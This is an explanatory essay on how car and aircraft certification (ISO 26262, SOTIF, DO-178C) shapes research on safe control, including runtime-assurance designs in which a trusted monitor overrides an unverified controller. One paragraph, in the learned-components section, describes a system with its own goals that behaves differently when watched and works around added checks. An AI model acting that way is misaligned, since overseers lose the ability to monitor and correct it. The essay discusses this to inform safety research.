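# Car and aircraft certification as a source of safe control research

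## What the safety standards for cars and aircraft require

Certification is a formal finding, usually by a public authority, that a product meets its safety requirements. Airliners need it before they may carry passengers. Cars need either official approval or the maker's own formal declaration before anyone may sell them. The manufacturer has to produce evidence, including analyses of what could go wrong, test results, and records of how engineers wrote and checked the software. Some of this evidence is hard to produce, especially for computers that steer, brake or fly, so companies and governments pay for research into better ways to produce it. This research includes work on controllers that stay within safe limits, mathematical proofs about software, and methods of finding rare failures.

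People who worry about AI systems far more capable than anything in a car are also interested in these methods. Anyone deciding where to put money or effort would benefit from knowing which safety research industry pays for because it must certify products, and which it leaves undone. That depends first on what the rules require.

### Who certifies what

Aviation authorities approve the design of a new aircraft before it enters service. In the United States, a manufacturer with a new airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for this approval, called a type certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues type certificates in Europe, and a company that holds one authority's certificate can ask the other to validate it.

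The rules mostly state a result and leave the method open. For flutter, a dangerous vibration of the airframe, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an update of the rules on failures in large aeroplanes, lets applicants use analyses, wind tunnel tests, ground vibration tests, flight tests or whatever else the agency finds necessary. A method that the authority accepts is called a means of compliance. The best known one for airborne software is DO-178C, a guidance document from the American standards body RTCA, which the FAA and its European counterpart both recognise. Agreement on methods matters a good deal to manufacturers, because an applicant who wants both approvals has to satisfy both sets of rules where they differ. Almost every organisation that commented on the draft of the 2024 rule asked the FAA to move closer to the European text.

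In the European Union, cars need type approval, which means a government authority approves a vehicle type before it is sold. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its cars meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards if something seems wrong. One such investigation covers about 295,000 Hondas, after reports that automatic emergency brakes came on without cause. NHTSA lists 475 incidents after removing duplicates, with three crashes or fires and eight injuries.

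ISO 26262, the international industry standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, is voluntary and separate from both systems. Companies follow it mostly because carmakers require it in their contracts with suppliers, and because a company that ignored recognised good practice would struggle to defend itself in court after a crash.

### Unintended braking and ISO 26262

The brakes of a modern car form part of a control loop, and four terms describe any such loop. The state is the set of quantities that describe the system at a given moment, such as the car's speed, the speed of each wheel and the rate at which the car is turning. The controller is the device or program that reads the state through sensors and picks an action. That action is the command. For a brake controller it is a setting of valves that raises or lowers the hydraulic pressure at a wheel. A disturbance is anything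 outside the controller that also changes the state, such as a patch of ice or a gust of wind. In symbols:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t)), with u(t) = k(x(t))

Here x is the state, u the command, d the disturbance, f the physics of the car and k the controller. In antilock braking, for example, when a wheel starts to slip, the controller lowers the brake pressure at that wheel until the tyre grips again, then raises it. The designer chooses k but cannot influence d, so a safety claim about a controller has to hold for a range of disturbances.

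ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable by the moral standards of the society concerned, so a car can meet the standard and still carry some risk. Becker, Arthur and Brewer's study for NHTSA, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (2018), works through the first phase of the standard and shows how hazards are graded.

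They took each command that the brake controller can issue and considered what would follow if it came at the wrong moment, too strongly, for too long or not at all. One of the results is the case in which the controller raises the pressure at all four wheels although the driver is not braking and no other system in the car has requested it. The car slows down for no reason. They then set the hazards against 201 driving situations, which combine speed, road surface, bends, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians, and graded each combination on three scales:

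- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It grades how often a car is in the situation, and has nothing to do with how often the brakes fail.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). It covers the driver and anyone else who could react in time.

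A table in the standard converts the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the most demanding. The rating below A is "QM", for quality management, which means that ordinary good engineering is enough. If none of the grades is zero, the rating depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

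If a driver swerves and brakes hard at motorway speed in heavy traffic while a malfunction keeps stability control from helping, the outcome may be fatal (S3) and the car is close to uncontrollable (C3), but drivers seldom make that manoeuvre (E2), so the level is only B. Hard braking at medium speed in heavy traffic is very common (E4), and losing control over the car's speed in that situation rates D. A hazard takes the level of its worst situation. Becker and colleagues rated unintended deceleration D, which in the table requires the top grade on all three scales.

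Once a hazard has been assigned a level, engineers turn it into a safety goal, here to prevent unintended deceleration in all operating conditions. Some manufacturers attach a number to the goal, such as 0.2 g. Analysts then identify what could violate it, such as a short circuit, corrupted firmware, or a flaw in the logic that chooses between conflicting braking requests. They write requirements to guard against these problems, such as a second measurement path for critical sensors, an extra processor that checks the main one, and a safe state that the system enters when it detects a fault. The whole brake system ended up with eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements. A higher level requires stricter methods for designing and testing everything that serves the goal.

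The study reports weaknesses in this procedure. Two analysts assessing unintended acceleration gave the same driving situation different controllability grades and never agreed. A difference of one grade changes the level by one letter. The level also depends on which system is being analyzed. An unintended swerve may be rated lower as a brake hazard than as a steering hazard, because analysts of the brakes assume that the driver can still steer.

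### A flight-control failure and DO-178C

In 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft lost little height and the rest of the flight was uneventful, according to EASA's directive (2026). Airbus suspected one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* reported that investigators linked the event to corrupted data, probably caused by intense solar radiation.

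*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarises the definitions safety engineers use to distinguish faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a memory cell upset by radiation. An error is a wrong value that results from the fault. A failure occurs when the function no longer does what it should, in this case when an elevator moves by itself.

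Certification requirements depend on the failure condition, meaning the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. EASA's worst case was an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the strength of the structure. That fits the FAA's definition of a catastrophic failure condition, which involves multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Under the rule, such a condition must be extremely improbable, meaning so rare that nobody expects it in the combined lifetime of every aeroplane of the type. It also must not result from any single failure, however unlikely. Since 2024 the FAA has also limited pairs of failures in which one can lie hidden for more than one flight. The combined probability of the hidden failures must be at most 1 in 1,000, and if one of them is already present, the remaining chance of catastrophe must still be remote.

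European guidance defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, as Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, explains. The directive on the A320 computers affected around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would need about 55 years to accumulate a billion hours. No test programme comes near that, so the evidence has to come from something other than accumulated flight hours, which largely explains why aviation funds analysis and proof.

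The failure condition also determines the software level. The table lists the FAA's categories with the corresponding DO-178C levels and the number of objectives at each level. The objective counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | How rare it must be | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities | Extremely improbable (10⁻⁹ per flight hour) | A | 71 |
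| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote (10⁻⁷) | B | 69 |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possible injuries | Remote (10⁻⁵) | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight | No limit in this rule | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit in this rule | E | 0 |

Software that can move an aircraft's elevator on its own belongs at level A. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, a toolmaker's guide to the previous edition of the standard, uses fly-by-wire (computer control of the aircraft's control surfaces) as its example for that level.

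The probabilities in the table apply to the failure condition, and DO-178C does not convert them into a failure rate for the program. Software does not wear out. Its bugs are present from the start and cause failures when particular inputs trigger them, and nobody knows how to measure a rate of one in a billion for such failures. DO-178C therefore requires rigorous development instead of a numerical failure rate. Its objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and the control of changes, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do some of the checking.

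The levels differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program releases the thrust reversers only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and two with only one of them true. Engineers call these measures structural coverage. If the tests written from the requirements leave some code unexecuted, either a test is missing or the code does something that nobody required.

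That inference works only because DO-178C also requires a trace, which links each system requirement to software requirements, those to more detailed requirements, and the detailed ones to lines of source code and to tests. The links can also be followed backwards, so an auditor can start from a line of code and find out why it exists.

### Danger without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. A car can also work exactly as designed and still cause a crash, because the design was not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera with no faulty parts or code may fail to recognise a pedestrian in unusual light, and ISO 26262 does not grade that hazard.

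ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a second standard, fills this gap. It defines SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, as the absence of unreasonable risk from functions inadequate for their purpose or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It began as a preliminary specification, aimed mainly at emergency braking and driver assistance, and the full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it in 2022. Its examples of inadequacy include functions that cannot correctly comprehend a situation, including those that use machine learning. The process based on this definition consists largely of searching for situations that expose such weaknesses.

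The Honda braking problem could fall under either standard, depending on its cause. If a software bug triggered the braking, ISO 26262 applies. *Risk Assessment*, guidance from the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source software for self-driving cars, uses the same example. If the radar worked as designed but mistook a harmless object for an obstacle, the problem falls under SOTIF. In the case summary, *Forward Collision Avoidance*, Honda argues that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limitations. SOTIF would still apply in that case, because a manufacturer could foresee a misunderstanding common enough to produce many complaints.

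Engineers verify a system by checking it against its specification, the written statement of what it must and must not do. They validate it by checking whether the specification was right for the job. An emergency brake that stops the car for every radar echo above a stated strength may pass verification, but it should fail validation because it would also stop for a steel plate in the road. A specification for a brake valve is fairly easy to write, but nobody has a complete one for "recognise a pedestrian", so engineers rely more heavily on validation there.

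### Learned components and the missing trace

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. It is usually a neural network, a program that multiplies its inputs by many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are correct often enough. Aircraft makers want learned components for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as seeing in poor visibility.

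*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes the difficulty of tracing requirements through a neural network for certification. A requirement such as "detect the runway" can be traced to a data set, then to a training run, then to a file of weights, but no further. An engineer can easily trace the short code that does the multiplying, but that code would be the same if the network had learned to detect something else. The weights make the network a runway detector, and no one can point to a particular weight and name the requirement it serves.

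Structural coverage is also a weak test of a neural network. Every input exercises practically every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. Full coverage is hard to achieve in ordinary software and is meaningful there, but in a network it doesn't show whether the network has unwanted behaviour. In practice, developers also train the network on powerful computers and then move it to small ones on the aircraft, which may give slightly different results.

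A trained network with fixed weights still responds consistently to similar inputs, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, but the argument for why its behaviour is acceptable is weaker. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), an industry review of the existing standards published jointly with SAE's European counterpart, concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

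The FAA has nevertheless agreed to a means of compliance for one neural network. Collins built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. It chose this task because little depends on the network's output. The pilot makes the decision, and the software is at level D. Collins gave the FAA an account of the training data, the training process and the test results. It also described the network's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. For an automated car, these might be dry motorways in daylight below a certain speed. For a learned component, the domain partly makes up for the missing requirements, because it determines which data the developers must collect and where the test results count as evidence. The FAA's agreement covers only this one function. Both industries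 are still developing general rules for learned components, and the problem is far harder at level A.

All the hazards so far come from parts that break, designs that fall short, or people who misunderstand them. None of the standards described here has a category for a system with goals of its own, meaning one that chooses actions to bring about outcomes its designers did not intend, including by working around obstacles. A dog trained not to take food from the kitchen table can behave this way. It leaves the food alone while its owner is in the room, takes it when he goes out, and learns to work the handle when he shuts the door. A broken wheel-speed sensor, by contrast, gives the same bad readings whether or not anyone is watching, and it does not work around a second sensor that engineers add to catch them.

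## How a certification requirement becomes a research budget

A safety rule leads to research when a company has a product it expects to sell and there is no agreed way to show that the product is safe. Without an accepted means of compliance, the maker of an aircraft system cannot get approval, however good the system is. Someone then writes down what evidence is missing, and someone, often not the company, pays for work on it. Aviation authorities, defence laboratories and science agencies all fund the same methods for their own reasons.

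One example is ACAS Xu, an American collision avoidance system for drones. It looks up its advice (turn left, turn right, carry on) in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for approved aircraft computers. Researchers found that a set of small neural networks could replace the table and fit into 3 megabytes, but nobody could show that the networks would never give a wrong alert. Testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still go wrong in an encounter they didn't simulate. Computer scientists then made these networks the test case for Reluplex, an algorithm that proves properties of neural networks.

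The pressure is weaker for cars, at least in the United States. An American carmaker certifies its own vehicles, so it can sell them without a method for showing they are safe, while an aircraft maker cannot. If the carmaker's certification turns out to be wrong, it pays later through recalls and lawsuits.

### Why testing alone is not enough

Some arithmetic shows that companies can't run a system for long enough to judge its safety by counting failures, which is why this research is necessary.

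Suppose a car has a fatal crash with probability r in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

A car that averages r fatal crashes per mile has a probability of e^(−rn) of driving n miles without one. If that probability is 5%, a test of n miles without a fatal crash gives 95% confidence that the tested car's true rate is below r. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the test has to last about 3/r miles.

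*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American research institute, applies this formula to road deaths in the United States. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

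The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises it to about 435 million. If nobody dies and the standard is 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the test would take about 64 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A car with half the death rate would need twice as many miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to learn something useful about the injury rate.

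Other estimates are in the same range. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND's model required 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, Volvo's required 5 billion for a 50% improvement, and the model from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, required 30 billion for 99.9%. It criticises all three for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism is fair for small counts, but it doesn't make testing practical. RAND's 275 million miles come from a formula that doesn't use the bell curve, and with 96 expected deaths the bell curve is a reasonable approximation.

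A better objection is that no developer starts from complete ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor argues that the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence a company had before it put the car on the road. Nobody would develop such a vehicle without many precautions, and those should count for something. This seems right, and it strengthens the case for research. If test miles can only add to earlier confidence, that confidence has to come from analysis, simulation or proof, and somebody has to develop those methods. A company can also collect the miles after launch, but then the public is taking part in the test.

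The same arithmetic applies to aircraft, but the permitted failure rates are far lower. According to *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), claiming a failure rate below 10⁻ˣ per hour with 95% confidence requires 3 × 10ˣ hours of operation without a failure. For 99% confidence, it requires 4.6 × 10ˣ hours. The limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, so a test at 95% confidence would have to last 3 billion hours. The A320s affected by the recent directive would together take about 167 years to fly that many hours.

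Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made this case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one computer would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With 10,000 computers the wait would be 114 years, but fault-tolerant computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

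Most of the paper deals with ways around the problem. For example, a tester might run the program faster than real time, which works for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a test of each input takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second, so testing can't go much faster than real time. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

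Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The benefit of redundancy, the most tempting shortcut, depends on how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft does what at least two of the three programs agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make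 the same mistakes, which makes this calculation worthless. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable programs, testing can't establish how often this happens. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a tester could watch for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure.

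The formula also assumes conditions that are hard to meet. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in service, and the testers must notice every failure. Ladkin describes a program whose developer was sure that it did not depend on satellite navigation, because it needed no location data and the developer had deliberately avoided any such dependence. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. The developer could not have learned of the dependence from years of trouble-free operation without a jammer nearby.

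Butler and Finelli saw two options and disliked both: accept lower reliability, or stop trying to measure it by experiment. DO-178C takes the second option, which creates demand for methods of reasoning from how a program works. But no experiment can show that formal proof gives more reliable software than redundancy at one failure in a billion hours, because nobody can observe failures that rare in software built either way. An authority that accepts proofs as evidence does so because it finds the reasoning convincing.

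### From a missing method to a list of research topics

An authority has to be persuaded in advance, so a written statement of what would persuade it is important. SAE International reviewed aviation standards and machine learning for this purpose. The committee set out what a new standard would need and the next steps towards writing one. A researcher looking for funding can use such a document almost as a list of topics that already have a customer.

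NASA's response to Europe's first draft guidance on machine learning shows how closely research can follow a list of certification objectives. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat went through the draft objective by objective and compared it with NASA's own research. That research was part of a project called System-Wide Safety, which included work on assuring complex autonomous systems and planned demonstrations in wildfire fighting, disaster relief and drone delivery of medical supplies.

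Some of the matches are specific. For example, the draft required developers to keep their training data and test data independent. This is hard with video, because two frames taken a moment apart are almost the same picture. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the network appears to perform much better than it does. NASA's researchers therefore cut the video into blocks, assigned whole blocks to training or testing, and threw away the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

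Another objective called for measurable guarantees that a network will work on new data. Brat points out that the draft's suggested methods assume the new data will statistically resemble the training data. This may be true for predicting how an airliner climbs, since one flight is much like another, but it probably isn't for recognising a runway. NASA instead built a series of test sets, each less like the training data than the last, to find out how different the data can be before a network's performance drops. This approach is sensible, but it only measures the drop and doesn't provide the guarantee the objective called for.

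Elsewhere the NASA column is empty or lists only work that is still needed. FRET, a tool that turns requirements written in restricted English into formal logic, would have to be extended to handle probabilities before it could express most requirements on a learned component. NASA had no work yet on what counts as a failure of a learned component, or on how to represent its faults in a safety analysis. This gap is serious because aircraft safety analysis usually begins by listing the ways each part can fail.

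Where the columns match, the research is useful for certification, but certification did not necessarily prompt it. Brat set out to find which existing NASA research applied to the draft, so much of that research must have started before the draft appeared. The entries marked as needs are better evidence that certification influenced research, since there the guidance pointed to work that nobody at NASA had begun.

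EASA also has a research project of its own, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which studied whether a trained model generalises to new data, whether the data are complete and representative, and whether the model is robust. EASA (2026) describes these topics as central to making AI assurance practicable in aviation. The agency issued its guidance in stages while it was drafting rules. It published a second version of its concept paper in March 2024, proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and proposed a third version of the concept paper in June 2026.

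Of the funding described here, MLEAP's is the most directly connected with certification, because the regulator itself needs the results. A regulator cannot judge an application without criteria for a good one. Public funding probably also has an economic reason. Once an authority accepts a general method, every competitor can use it, so no single company has much reason to pay for all of it. Collins Aerospace did pay for a narrow version that covered only its altitude network. EASA's paper explains what MLEAP is for but does not give its budget.

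### Military, scientific and company money

The US Air Force has different reasons for paying. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, Castrejon's article from the press office of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), profiles Kerianne Hobbs, who has worked on the laboratory's autonomy programmes since 2011. One of the systems she worked on takes control of a jet when it is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has passed out. By the laboratory's count, it has saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft. The system is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted component monitors a complex controller and overrides it when needed.

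In the article, the Air Force's motives are to keep its pilots alive, avoid losing expensive test aircraft and put new kinds of autonomy into service. It approves its own aircraft, so it has to answer the same question as a civil authority, but it is also the customer. It can accept a method for one test aircraft inside a restricted flight envelope, with a human ready to take over, long before anyone would accept it for an airliner.

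DARPA, the US defence department's agency for high-risk research, began a programme called Assured Autonomy in the late 2010s to address the problem of learned components. The programme aimed for continual assurance, in which checks on a vehicle or aircraft continue after approval, while it operates. This goes beyond what a type certificate traditionally involves and suits a military customer that expects to update its systems often.

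The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at American universities, pays for similar work to advance science and engineering in general. One of its larger projects in this area was *Correct-by-Design Control Software Synthesis for Highly Dynamic Systems*. Grizzle, Ames and colleagues describe its goal as a formal framework for producing control software that is correct by construction, for machines in which milliseconds separate safe behaviour from catastrophe. Examples in Grizzle's project abstract include a car losing traction in a fast corner, an unmanned aircraft landing and a two-legged robot hurrying through rubble after a disaster. Authorities regulate cars and aircraft, but none certifies rescue robots the way it certifies aircraft.

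Even where no authority is involved, companies such as makers of factory robots have an interest in these methods because checking software is expensive. Belta, Majumdar and colleagues observe that validation and verification take up a large part of the design budget for embedded control software. If a tool could generate a controller together with a proof that it meets its specification, the company would save much of the cost of checking it afterwards. Certification makes this saving larger because the company must produce more evidence.

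### Who paid for four well-known methods

If certification drives research on safe control, some trace of it should appear in the acknowledgements of the field's founding papers. Four methods recur in this literature. Simplex is an early design that lets a simple controller override a complex one. Control barrier functions limit a controller's commands so that the system stays inside a safe set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the states from which a system can still avoid danger. Reluplex is an algorithm for proving properties of neural networks.

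| Method | Who paid | Connection with certification |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex (Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*) | Unclear | Cannot be judged from the funding |
| Control barrier functions for cruise control (Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs*) | National Science Foundation, three awards | Indirect: proofs of safety for a car function |
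| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Unclear | Cannot be judged from the funding |
| Reluplex | Intel, in part | Direct: the test case is a certification problem |

The paper on cruise control appears to have little to do with certification. Ames and colleagues introduce adaptive cruise control as a promising technology for convenience, safety, traffic flow and fuel economy, and their introduction does not mention approval by any authority. They took their safe distance from the rule of thumb that drivers should keep a gap in metres of at least half their speed in kilometres per hour. Some of the mathematics came from work on making two-legged robots walk. The three awards that paid for the paper all belonged to the NSF project on correct-by-design software, and they also paid for the follow-up by Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016).

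Public science money paid for the general method in *Control barrier function based quadratic programs* (2014), but the car problem used to try it out came partly from a colleague who knew about cars. The acknowledgements thank Huei Peng, a member of the same NSF project at the University of Michigan, for many conversations about cruise control and for suggesting the model and the constraints.

Reluplex is more closely tied to certification. Its developers chose the drone collision-avoidance networks because of the certification problem, and they thanked Neal Suchy of the FAA for his comments. But the company that helped fund the work, Intel, makes computer chips. It is unclear from the acknowledgement whether Intel had cars or aircraft in mind or simply wanted better tools for checking neural networks. Certification still gave the research a well-defined question and a set of realistic networks,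 which can matter as much to a new method as a grant does.

The acknowledgements give some support to both explanations of what drives the field. Reluplex, MLEAP and the gaps that NASA found when it read the European draft suggest that certification does, because in each case the need for approval determined what the researchers worked on. Control barrier functions and the Air Force's work on runtime assurance suggest that defence and public science money does, with certification as one of several stated uses. The second explanation seems closer to the truth for the invention of the methods, and the first for the later effort to turn them into evidence that an authority will accept. However, two papers with known funders are a small sample, and clear information about the funding of Simplex or reachability could change this conclusion.

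Acknowledgements are also a poor guide to how much each funder contributed. Researchers must usually print grant numbers, but salaries at government laboratories don't have them. John Schierman, now a colleague of Hobbs at AFRL, spent about 20 years as a contractor before he joined, and most of his research in that time was on runtime assurance. The acknowledgements in a few papers don't contain enough information to reconstruct two decades of such contracts.

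The field's best-known survey, *Runtime Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, shows how much the two kinds of record can differ. Its public record names the National Science Foundation as its sponsor, with one award. That record comes from the foundation's own repository of work it has funded. Hobbs, the lead author, worked for the Air Force, began the survey while finishing her doctorate, and had spent years on the military systems it covers. Castrejon's article, written for the Air Force, presents the survey as an achievement of the laboratory and does not mention the foundation. In the article, Hobbs says the laboratory cares about the subject because methods for verifying a new kind of autonomous system typically arrive about ten years after the system itself. She hopes runtime assurance can serve as a stopgap until they do.

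## Runtime assurance: a simple trusted part that overrides a complex controller

Runtime assurance can serve as a stopgap because nobody has to verify the complex controller. If the trusted part works, the machine stays safe even when the complex controller makes mistakes. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name of Simplex, the best-known early design, to a 1998 conference paper on upgrading control software safely.

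### How Simplex works

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. Its brakes can take off up to 6 metres per second of speed every second (6 m/s²). A Simplex design for this car has four parts:

- The complex controller drives the car. It can be a neural network, a very large program or a human being, and nobody has proved that it is safe.
- The backup controller does one simple thing. In this case it brakes as hard as it can until the car stops.
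- The monitor measures the speed and the distance to the wall many times a second and calculates whether the backup could still stop the car in time.
- The switch passes on the complex controller's commands until the monitor finds that the backup is about to lose its last chance. Then it passes on the backup's commands instead.

A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, braking at 6 m/s², this car needs 400/12, or about 33 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks, so the switch has to happen while the wall is at least 35 metres away. Real brakes take a moment to build up pressure, which adds a few more metres.

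Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that none of this depends on how the complex controller works. The monitor needs the car's speed and position, but not the reason the car is heading for the wall.

The designer also has to decide when the complex controller gets control back. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the complex controller may head for the wall again, and the two controllers can alternate many times a second. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out the brakes and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched design avoids it by leaving the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the car stopping or a person resetting the system.

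Engineers disagree about how much proof the backup needs. Some want to verify it thoroughly in advance, along with the monitor and the switch. Others think the monitor can repeatedly simulate the backup from the current state while the machine is running. If the latest simulation ends in a crash, the machine carries out the last manoeuvre that was safe in simulation. Hobbs and colleagues say both approaches can give formal guarantees. The second requires less proof about the backup itself, but it depends on the simulator predicting the machine's motion correctly.

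### What it saves in certification

Software that could cause a catastrophe has to meet 71 objectives under DO-178C, and it is not obvious how a neural network could meet some of them. With runtime assurance, the manufacturer can concentrate on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are ordinary code and much smaller than the complex controller. The safety proof gets no harder as that controller grows, and the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat it when the controller changes.

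The approach could also achieve very low failure rates if the complex controller and the trusted parts fail independently. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the trusted parts miss one such command in a million. Multiplying the two rates gives one accident in a billion hours, which is the limit for catastrophic failures. Testers can measure the first rate directly, and about 3 million simulated emergencies without a miss would support the second. The same multiplication failed for separately written programs, and it fails here too if one fault can affect both the complex controller and the monitor.

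ASTM F3269, a standard for drones from ASTM International, turns runtime assurance into a certification strategy. The first edition came out in 2017. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include FAA and Boeing staff, describe a draft of the second. The draft calls the complex controller the complex function and the backup the recovery function. It also adds an input manager, which checks data for consistency before the trusted parts use them.

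The trusted parts must meet the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. If the complex function could cause a catastrophe, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet the highest level. The manufacturer still saves money because the trusted parts are small.

The draft also introduces a test called coverage. The designer lists the conditions in which the complex function is supposed to operate, such as a range of speeds or the reach of a sensor. Each condition needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer builds it or forbids the complex function to operate in that condition. This limits what runtime assurance can do for very capable controllers. A drone has to stay out of gusts that no simple autopilot can handle, even if its neural network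 can fly through them.

Runtime assurance appeals to companies partly because they could improve the complex function without certifying the aircraft again. The standard has a more modest stated goal of allowing upgrades after the first certification with as few changes to that certification as possible. For example, an upgrade that lets the drone fly faster could take it outside the existing coverage, and then the trusted parts would need new work too.

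Two of the draft's examples show how different the backup can be. One is an autopilot for small aircraft that keeps learning during flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the recovery function takes over, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. The other, studied by the German Aerospace Center, is a cargo drone that flies low over unpopulated areas. If it crosses the boundary of its permitted area, the trusted part ends the flight before the drone can reach people. Such a simple backup is acceptable only because nobody is on board.

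### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Around the third call, the aircraft rolled upright by itself and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

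The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Hobbs worked on at the Air Force Research Laboratory, had taken over. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the complex controller. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. When the path touches the buffer, the backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground.

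Its developers gave top priority to doing no harm, then to not interfering with the pilot, and only then to preventing collisions. To meet the first two requirements, the system must not activate during aerial refuelling or landing, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off.

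The developers therefore needed to know how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that the system should take over no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still avoid the ground, because an attentive pilot would have pulled up by then.

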